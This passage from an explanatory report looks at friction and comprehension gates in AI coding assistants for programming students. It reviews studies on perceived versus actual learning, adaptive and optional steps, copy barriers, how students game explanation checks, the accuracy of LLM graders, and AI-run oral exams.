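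Students responded more favorably to Lead-and-Reveal. In the second study, 26 students praised its step-by-step guidance, while 10 said it gave them too little flexibility in how to write the program and 9 said it took too long. Most students who received code with no activity also complained, saying that getting the solution directly didn't lead to meaningful learning.

Designers could deal with several of these complaints without making students think less. They could drop the trivial questions, explain why an answer is wrong and accept more than one correct approach. Slowness is harder to fix because the tools are partly meant to slow students down.

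People may accept a slow step if they get enough in return. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that each added an obstacle. All six obstacles increased the workload, and with each of them people took longer on average than with no AI.

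The most frustrating chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user had written. One participant called writing 100 words to get back 50 "not a good trade-off". The least frustrating chatbot had people draft their own answer first, then gave feedback and built on it, but it was the only one of the six that didn't help people remember what they had written. A chatbot that answered only with questions improved recall the most, raising the average score from 0.38 to 0.78 out of 1. However, it annoyed a participant who already knew what to argue and just wanted supporting information.

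People also felt that the writing was more their own, whichever obstacle they faced. A survey of frustration alone would not have shown this.

Students get more for their effort with an explanation gate than with most of these chatbots, because explaining a function usually takes less time than writing it. But students will compare the gate with an assistant that has no gate, which will nearly always be faster.

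### Feeling that you have learned

Asking students which version of an assistant taught them more may not give a reliable answer, because students in a well-known experiment on physics teaching got a similar question wrong.

Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and others ran the experiment in introductory courses at Harvard and published it as *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019). They randomly assigned students to learn about static equilibrium either from a lecture or by solving problems in small groups. In the group sessions, the instructor walked around offering help and showed the solution after each attempt. For the next topic, fluids, the students swapped formats. Both formats used the same content and handouts.

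After each class, the students rated it and took a 12-question test. According to The Hechinger Report, almost 150 students took part over two semesters. They scored higher after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. In interviews, some called the active classes "disjointed" and said they felt frustrated, confused and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. The researchers think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning poorly, while a fluent lecture made the material seem easier than it was.

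Working code from an assistant could mislead students in the same way, since it is easy to follow and solves the exercise. Students who had to explain the code would find out what they didn't understand, which might feel like learning less.

The pattern isn't universal. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised experiment in which students tried both methods, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that students who already have a degree may be better at judging their own learning. How the teacher runs the class may also matter. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little, and, as its title indicates,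 links these perceptions to how instructors guided the work.

The Harvard instructors did not try to persuade students that either method was better. In TheScienceBreaker, the researchers advise teachers to "sell" active learning by telling students that struggle is a sign of deep learning. A course could introduce an explanation gate in the same way, and could make the case more convincing by showing students their own results on exercises with and without it. But students can also struggle because a question is badly written, and a teacher who dismissed every complaint as evidence of learning would miss the trivial questions that Kazemitabaar's participants described.

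Ratings are therefore a poor measure of what students learned, and a course should measure that with an unassisted test. Ratings may be more useful as a warning that students are about to stop using the tool. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that professionals making serious decisions may accept demanding systems, but that consumers typically abandon them, however much the demands improve their decisions. This is Riva's judgement, not a measured rate. Students fall somewhere between the two groups, since a course can require them to use a tool but can't watch what they do at home.

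### Adapting the step to the learner

Interrupting people less often is one way to reduce the annoyance. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they were likely to improve the decision considerably. They also suggested that stricter steps might suit people low in need for cognition, who seemed not to mind them.

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that adapts its help. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as an inactive 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

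The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who received these kinds of help more or less at random. They then used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the highest reward, to work out the best kind of help for each situation. The reward combined two aims:

reward = (1 − λ) × correct answer now + λ × correct answer later without AI

Setting λ to 0 produced a policy, or set of rules for choosing the help, optimized only for accurate decisions, while setting it to 1 produced one optimized only for learning. Both policies chose the help based on the person's need for cognition, what they seemed to know, and whether the AI was right about that question.

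In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy consistently led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. But the researchers had planted the AI's mistakes, so the system could withhold advice whenever it was wrong. No coding assistant has that information about its own code. It can run tests, but if it could identify the functions that were still wrong, it could fix them instead of withholding them.

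Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on the later questions with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = .02), but no better than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. People high in need for cognition learned about the same amount with every policy. In the second experiment, neither group learned significantly more with the learning policy than with the others. The researchers suggest this was partly because they had replaced some practice questions with test questions.

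The results on ratings are more encouraging. Neither experiment showed a trade-off between learning and enjoyment, and in the first, low scorers who enjoyed the task more also tended to learn more. But none of the four kinds of help required people to explain anything, so it's unclear whether the same would be true of a tool that does.

In the second experiment, low scorers who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations (p = .04), but they were misled more often when the AI was wrong (p = .04). Reducing one of the two harms described at the start can therefore make the other worse. An assistant that adapts to the learner needs a clear aim, which on an introductory course should usually be learning.

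How students use an AI assistant may be a better guide to who needs a forcing step than a personality questionnaire. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's overreliance on AI stayed stable throughout the study but was only marginally related to need for cognition and other personality traits. It suggests adapting to people's behavior as they use the AI. A coding assistant could check whether students run or edit code after accepting it, and how well they do on short exercises without AI. A student who keeps accepting code untouched and then can't write anything similar would get more questions, while others would get fewer.

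### Fading the step out

Fading means reducing support, or in this case a requirement, as the learner improves. For example, an assistant might ask for a full explanation of a student's first few loops, then for a single prediction, and then for nothing until the course reaches a new kind of loop. Students would have fewer interruptions and something to work towards.

The evidence for relaxing an explanation requirement as learners improve is indirect. In the DeepCodeTutor trial, beginners gained most from the tutor. People who scored high on need for cognition objected most to forcing in the meal experiment, and in the 2024 experiments they learned about equally well with every policy. This suggests that some capable students could skip the step with little loss of learning. But neither the VibeCheck experiment nor the Kazemitabaar studies reduced the requirement as people improved, so they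 didn't test whether the benefit would last.

In the antibiotic trial, doctors drifted back towards their old habits after the justification prompt disappeared, so a course should remove the explanation step only provisionally. If a student who no longer gets questions about loops does badly on an unassisted exercise a few weeks later, the questions could return for a while.

Students' results on the unassisted exercise should also determine when the tool starts phasing out the explanation requirement. If this depended on how many explanations they had passed, students might focus on learning which phrases the grading model accepts.

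### Letting learners choose

Kazemitabaar and colleagues imagine that students would choose their type of activity outside an experiment, but they haven't tested this. Chen and Gero's results give some reason to try it, because their participants reacted very differently to the same obstacle. Questions that annoyed one participant, who already had an argument, gave another useful directions to think in.

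Students may not choose what teaches them most, though. If the physics students had picked their classes by how much they felt they were learning, many would have chosen the lectures. Instructors could limit this risk by offering only activities they would be happy for any student to choose. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, a student might choose between predicting what it returns for a list of negative numbers and explaining why it starts from the first item instead of zero. Both activities make the student think about the same possible mistake.

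Letting students skip a few questions would address another common complaint, that some questions are trivial. With three skips per assignment, a student could pass over a trivial question but couldn't avoid the questions altogether. Teachers could also see which questions students skip. If most of the class skips a question and still does well on the same material without AI, it probably isn't worth asking.

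### Making code harder to copy

Olatunji and colleagues use a milder obstacle, putting invisible characters into generated code. They call this a soft barrier because students can still read the code and ask for as much of it as they like.

The barrier didn't seem to annoy people much. In the pilot, participants with the barrier rated their frustration at 1.67 out of 5 on the first task and 1.83 on the second, while those without it gave 1.00 on both. They also gave higher ratings for how well they understood the code (4.50 vs. 3.00 on the first task) and how much the assistant had helped them learn (4.00 vs. 2.83). But nobody tested what they had learned, and the Harvard experiment shows why such impressions need checking.

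The barrier may also misdirect effort. Participants with the barrier needed about two more attempts on the first task, and they may have spent some of those attempts tracking down an invisible character unrelated to the exercise. The obvious way around the barrier is to retype the code, which didn't seem to help people learn in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

The method also relies on the model to insert the characters, and models vary in how well they do this. On one set of programming problems, invisible characters broke 99.7% of the correct solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.6% of those from GPT-5.2. Students can also ask the model for clean code or remove the characters with a simple tool, and the characters may interfere with the screen readers that blind students use. Olatunji and colleagues say that using the barrier without telling people would be deceptive, and they present it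 as a research probe, not a finished product. Once students know about the barrier, openly asking them to explain or test the code seems a better use of the same few minutes.

### When students can use a different assistant

None of these remedies stops a student from switching to another assistant. The main AI companies made their learning features optional, so users could turn them on when they wanted to learn and off when they wanted an answer. In 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode that works through problems with questions and hints, and Google added a similar feature, Guided Learning, to Gemini. Anthropic introduced a learning style for Claude Code in which the agent leaves small pieces of code for the user to write.

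Making the step optional avoids most of the resentment, because people who would hate it never turn it on. But its popularity is then a poor guide to whether it works, because the people who use it are probably keener to learn than those who don't. In data Buçinca and colleagues collected in 2024, people who scored high on need for cognition pressed the button for the AI's suggestion 52% of the time, compared with 21% for low scorers. Low scorers might press more often for finished code, which saves effort, but the result suggests they would rarely open an optional explanation.

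Suppose a course used the VibeCheck gate and, as in the experiment, 62% of the students who kept using it could repair their programs, compared with 23% of those who left for an unrestricted assistant. If half the class left, about 42% of all students could repair their programs. A milder step with half the benefit would do just as well if everyone kept using it. The strict gate would do worse than the milder step if the students who left were those it would have helped most.

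Course rules can only partly reduce switching. Olatunji and colleagues note that bans on AI are hard to enforce and that ordinary editing can defeat software meant to detect AI-written code. Even in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, where researchers ran the session, many participants ignored an instruction not to use AI. A rule that students must use only the course's assistant would be about as hard to enforce at home as a ban.

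Giving students reasons to keep using the tool would probably work better. Olatunji and colleagues note that universities are starting to run their own assistants. Such an assistant could have access to the assignment, the teacher's tests and the student's earlier mistakes, which a general one lacks. It could also provide code for routine work without asking questions, so that students wouldn't need a second tool. Occasional supervised exercises without AI would give students another reason to keep using the assistant, especially if the exercises counted towards the grade and resembled the assistant's questions.

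## Can learners pass an explanation check without understanding the code?

Students who keep using a course's assistant can still pass its explanation checks by submitting acceptable text without understanding the code. Researchers who study tutoring software call it "gaming the system" when students exploit how the software works instead of learning the material. The problem long predates AI assistants. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* cites Ryan Baker's 2005 doctoral thesis on tutoring software that adapts to this behavior.

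A gate can also make the opposite mistake and block a student who has explained the code well.

### Passing with an empty explanation

Suppose a gate asks a student to explain this function:

```python
def longest(words):
    best = ""
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(best):
            best = word
    return best
```

The easiest answer is to translate it line by line:

> It sets best to an empty string and goes through the words. If the length of a word is greater than the length of best, it sets best to that word. Then it returns best.

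A student could accurately describe each line of a function without noticing that the function finds the longest word. VibeCheck's rubric should reject such an explanation, but other scoring methods can miss the problem. In one of them, a language model writes new code from the student's explanation, and the software tests that code. A line-by-line description contains enough information for the model to write code that passes. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) points out that this method treats a description of the separate parts as equal to one that states their overall purpose.

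Some students may just wait for the answer. With Explain-before-Usage, a student could get it by typing a random letter three times. VibeCheck prevented this by never revealing the answer, but that could leave a stuck student unable to continue.

Students can also learn which phrases pass the check, which is easier with a gate like VibeCheck that used the same question every time. For the function above, a student might write that "the loop checks each item before updating best, which keeps the result consistent". This sounds like cause and effect but explains almost nothing about the code. Models sometimes give credit for the right vocabulary alone. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a lecturer compared the AI's grades on a handwritten exam with human grades and overrode seven of the AI's, some because it had given credit for keywords without any depth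 of understanding.

Pasting an explanation from another model is the hardest workaround to prevent. Disabling paste would only make students retype the explanation. VibeCheck's participants had Claude open beside their code and could have asked it to explain the code it had written. Sankaranarayanan describes monitoring the clipboard of the group that had no AI, but not of the people answering the gate's questions. Students may still learn from a copied explanation if they read it, but probably not if they don't.

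It's unclear how often learners in the VibeCheck experiment passed the explanation gate without understanding their code. Sankaranarayanan identifies one participant who tried to game the gate with answers that restated the code. This person's application scored 82%, but they couldn't repair it afterwards. Others in the gate group also failed the repair, but so did some people who had written their own code, so failing doesn't mean their explanations were empty. The plugin saved the length and score of each explanation but not the text, so nobody can check which passes were deserved.

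Better questions would stop some of these tricks. The gate could require learners to say what `longest` returns when two words tie, and what would change if `>` became `>=`. The function returns the first of the two, and with `>=` it would return the second. A line-by-line translation doesn't answer either question, but a learner could easily get both answers from another model.

### How well do language models grade explanations?

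Programming teachers already use "Explain in Plain English" questions, which ask students to read a short piece of code and describe what it does overall. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* that GPT-4 graded such answers with 86% accuracy in earlier research, and that the best graders reached 86% to 88%. One of the best graders was a simple statistical model that used only which words an answer contained, and it did about as well as typical human graders.

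GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. But these figures come from ordinary students, few of whom were probably trying to fool the grader. A grader that relies on vocabulary can be accurate as long as the students who use the right words are mostly the ones who understand the code. Its accuracy would fall once other students learned which words to use.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) looked at a related task, rating the feedback that students received on their descriptions of code. Human raters' average agreement was about 0.8 with each other and about 0.7 with a language model. The human raters had practised applying the rubric together, while the model only received a copy.

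A grader can also agree with a human on most answers and still pass many of the bad ones. In an example from Jarmak, two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers, passing 85 and failing 5. Of the other 10, each grader fails 5 that the other passes. If one grader is a human whose judgement is correct, the other has passed half of the 10 bad answers. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is only about 0.44 here.

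Small changes to a scorer's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade code that 570 students wrote for a computer vision exam. The best model's total differed from the average of two human graders by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two humans differed by 2.61. The researchers then added a short instruction to grade harshly and never give partial credit to code that didn't run correctly. This made 14 of 17 open-weight (downloadable) models far too inaccurate to use, and three of them gave almost no credit. Leading closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed less and remained usable.

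On a second exam, the same instruction made seven models more accurate, because they had been too generous before. A teacher therefore can't assume that "be strict" will work as intended in a gate, and should test any new wording on real answers first. The models' comments also didn't always match their scores. In two runs that Habibullah and colleagues checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the answers that got zero came with comments listing partial credit. A student at a gate could therefore receive encouraging feedback and still be denied the code.

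Sankaranarayanan calibrated VibeCheck's scale with an expert learning designer's help but doesn't report how often GPT-4o's scores matched a human's. The experiment can show that people repaired more code after using the gate without showing that the gate judged their explanations correctly.

### What the errors mean for 100 explanations

Suppose 100 students each explain some generated code, and 60 of the explanations show real understanding. The 60 is a guess, but a plausible one. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from before generative AI in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code.

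Suppose also that the scorer wrongly blocks 10% of good explanations and wrongly passes 20% of empty ones.

- **Good explanations:** 54 pass and 6 do not.
- **Empty explanations:** 8 pass and 32 do not.

Of the 100 explanations, 62 pass, and 8 of those (13%) are empty. The scorer classifies 86 of the 100 correctly, the same accuracy as GPT-4 in the earlier research.

A stricter scorer could have the same accuracy with very different results. If it wrongly blocked 20% of good explanations and passed only 5% of empty ones, it would block 12 students who understood the code and pass 2 who didn't. A teacher choosing a scorer therefore needs to know both error rates, not just the overall accuracy.

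The results also depend on how many learners in the class understand the code. If only 20 of the 100 explanations showed understanding, the first scorer would pass 18 of them and 16 of the 80 empty ones, so nearly half of the explanations it passed would be empty. This might happen early in a course, when a gate seems most useful.

Most gates let students try again. The table shows the results for the first scorer, assuming that every blocked student submits another answer of the same quality and that the scorer's errors are independent across attempts.

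| Attempts allowed | Good explanations still blocked | Empty explanations passed | Share of passes that are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 25% |

Letting learners retry almost eliminates cases where the check wrongly rejects a correct explanation, but it also lets more empty explanations through. In *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, Azad, Chen and colleagues found that allowing multiple attempts on a real midterm could eliminate the wrongful rejections from students' first attempts.

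If the gate's feedback helps students understand the code between attempts, fewer empty explanations will pass than the table shows. Wrongful blocks will be more common than it shows if the scorer keeps misreading how a particular student writes.

### Which mistake is worse, and for whom?

Wrongly passing a learner's explanation is probably worse for learning than wrongly blocking it. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied students using an AI grader for code explanations. According to Orgill and colleagues, wrongful passes harmed learning because students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader had marked them correct. Wrongful blocks harmed only some students, and the others were probably more engaged with the material.

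Teachers are also less likely to hear about wrongful passes. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that students don't usually complain about points they didn't earn. A teacher who adjusts an explanation check only in response to complaints will tend to make it more lenient, which lets more empty explanations through. Reading a random sample of passed explanations every week would give the teacher less biased evidence.

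Wrongly blocking students hurts their opinion of the tool more than wrongly letting them pass. Hsu, Li and colleagues surveyed and interviewed students whose homework and exam credit depended on a grader that was about 90% accurate. The students overestimated how often it marked correct answers wrong, and those with higher estimates were more dissatisfied and felt more strongly that the grader was unfair. Some wrongly believed that it only looked for keywords, and such beliefs could lead them to write worse answers.

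Orgill and colleagues randomly assigned 155 introductory students to use a GPT-4 grader with or without information about how it worked and how accurate it was. Informed students rated its accuracy higher (0.90 vs. 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2), but they were no more willing to have it grade a test. The information included advice to reword an answer if the grader marked it wrong. This is sensible advice for students who understand the code, but it also encourages those who don't to keep rewording their answer until it passes.

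Students writing in a second language could be wrongly blocked more often, because they may understand a loop but describe it awkwardly or briefly. None of these studies compared error rates for first- and second-language writers, so the size of the problem is unknown. In the course that Sarne and colleagues studied, students could take an AI-run exam in Hebrew, the language of instruction, or in English. On the last exercise, the median score was 82 in English and 88 in Hebrew. The students who chose English also had lower grades in general, and the researchers found no detectable difference after adjusting for this. But only about 20 students took that exam in English, so the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage.

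One remedy is to let students explain code in whichever language they write best. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* reports that generating code from an explanation can work in several languages. Another is to ask for predictions or test cases, which need much less writing than an explanation.

Students should be able to appeal the AI's verdict to a person, but that person shouldn't see the verdict before judging the work. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a score labelled as coming from AI or from another teacher. The AI label made the fairness gap from overly harsh scores 22% larger, but it made no significant difference when scores were too lenient.

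When the aim is learning, a fairly strict scorer with several attempts seems the best compromise. If the last attempt fails, the gate could release the code but record the explanation as unresolved, so the student could continue working and the teacher would know not to count it as a pass.

### Examining students after they submit

A course can also question students about a program under supervision after they finish it. Sarne and colleagues did this with AI examiners in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where students could use AI to write their programs. In spring 2026, the system examined all 247 students over three exercises, in 546 sittings.

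Each exam was a typed dialogue of up to 16 minutes, excluding the time the AI took to prepare its questions. Students sat alone in a room with cameras, at a computer that blocked other applications. The AI examiner, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, asked three questions about particular lines of the student's program and adjusted their difficulty based on the answers. One student, for example, had to explain why the program reset certain data between runs and what would happen if it didn't.

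These conditions make the tricks described above much harder because students can't paste from another model, don't get an answer by waiting, and don't know which lines the questions will cover.

A second AI model graded the transcript without direct access to the program, and a third graded the program without seeing the exam. The table shows how closely the exam score on the last exercise related to other measures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

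| Compared with the exam score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Quality of the same program, as graded by AI | −0.07 |
| Student's grade average across the degree | 0.42 |
| Same student's exam score on an earlier exercise | 0.31 |
| Number of words the student typed | 0.37 |

The exam showed clear differences between students that the course's automated tests did not show. On the second exercise, more than 99% of the examined students scored at least 90 on the tests, but their exam scores ranged from 15 to 93.

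It's less clear what the exam measured. Scores were unrelated to code quality, which we would expect when AI can write the program and its quality is weak evidence about the student, but random scores would be unrelated too. The link with grade averages shows that the scores weren't random. But good students might do better because they understand their programs, write well, or are good at exams. Longer answers scored higher, though controlling for length only reduced the correlation with grades from 0.42 to 0.35.

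The evidence lacks a crucial comparison with human examiners. Two teaching assistants read samples of the questions, answers and scores and found them sound, but they didn't grade the exams independently. When the researchers had the AI regrade 50 transcripts five times each, its scores were very consistent, but this doesn't show that they were right. Staff upheld all five appeals that students made against their exam scores. In another case, a student couldn't explain a line that stopped a loop in their own program, wrongly said that the loop kept running, and then said they hadn't written the line. The system gave this student 69 out of 100, which would be a pass in many courses.

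A single sitting is also a weak basis for a grade, since the correlation between two exams was 0.31. Other researchers found a similar correlation, 0.34, for short oral exams given by staff, so the AI exam may be no less reliable than those. Sarne and colleagues recommend using more than one sitting, which would be affordable because the AI cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average. Running the system took a teaching assistant about 40 hours over the semester, while human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the exams alone.

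An exam after submission doesn't stop students from building on code they don't understand, but knowing that the questions are coming might change how they work. After the last exam, students agreed more strongly than before it that preparing had deepened their understanding of their code. But this is only their impression, and the study didn't test whether they learned more than students who faced no exam. A course could use a light check in the editor for practice and a supervised exam for grades, which would give students less reason to cheat on the check.

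### Comprehension gates at work

Some professional programmers want similar checks for their teams. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources about developers losing their understanding of the software they build with AI. Most were blog posts and articles by practitioners. A common proposal was a "comprehension gate", which requires developers to show that they understand AI-generated code before they accept it or merge it into the shared project.

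The proposals vary in strictness. One is that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it reaches users. Another is that the programmer should explain how the code normally works, how it can fail and why they chose that approach. The strictest sets up the coding agent to quiz developers on their changes and block them from saving those changes to the project's history until they can explain them. Others would reserve close human attention for riskier code, such as code that handles payments, manages logins or deletes data.

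Tavantzis and colleagues suggest using code review as the gate, where a colleague checks a change before it is merged. If the person submitting the change can't explain it, the reviewer should treat this as a gap in knowledge to close before merging, not as grounds to reject the work. A colleague can follow up on a vague answer and may have to maintain the code later, so the explanation has a real reader, as the written reasons did in the antibiotic trial.

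Professionals also have reasons to fake understanding, especially if managers measure their comprehension. Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies to measure comprehension only for whole teams and never to use it to judge individuals, because people who fear a bad score may hide what they don't know. A programming course has to grade individuals, so it can't follow this advice completely, but it can leave the explanations students write while learning ungraded so that admitting confusion doesn't lower their grades.

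These are all recommendations. The review collected practitioners' opinions and experiences. It didn't test whether comprehension gates improve understanding or reduce faults, and it calls for research on both questions.
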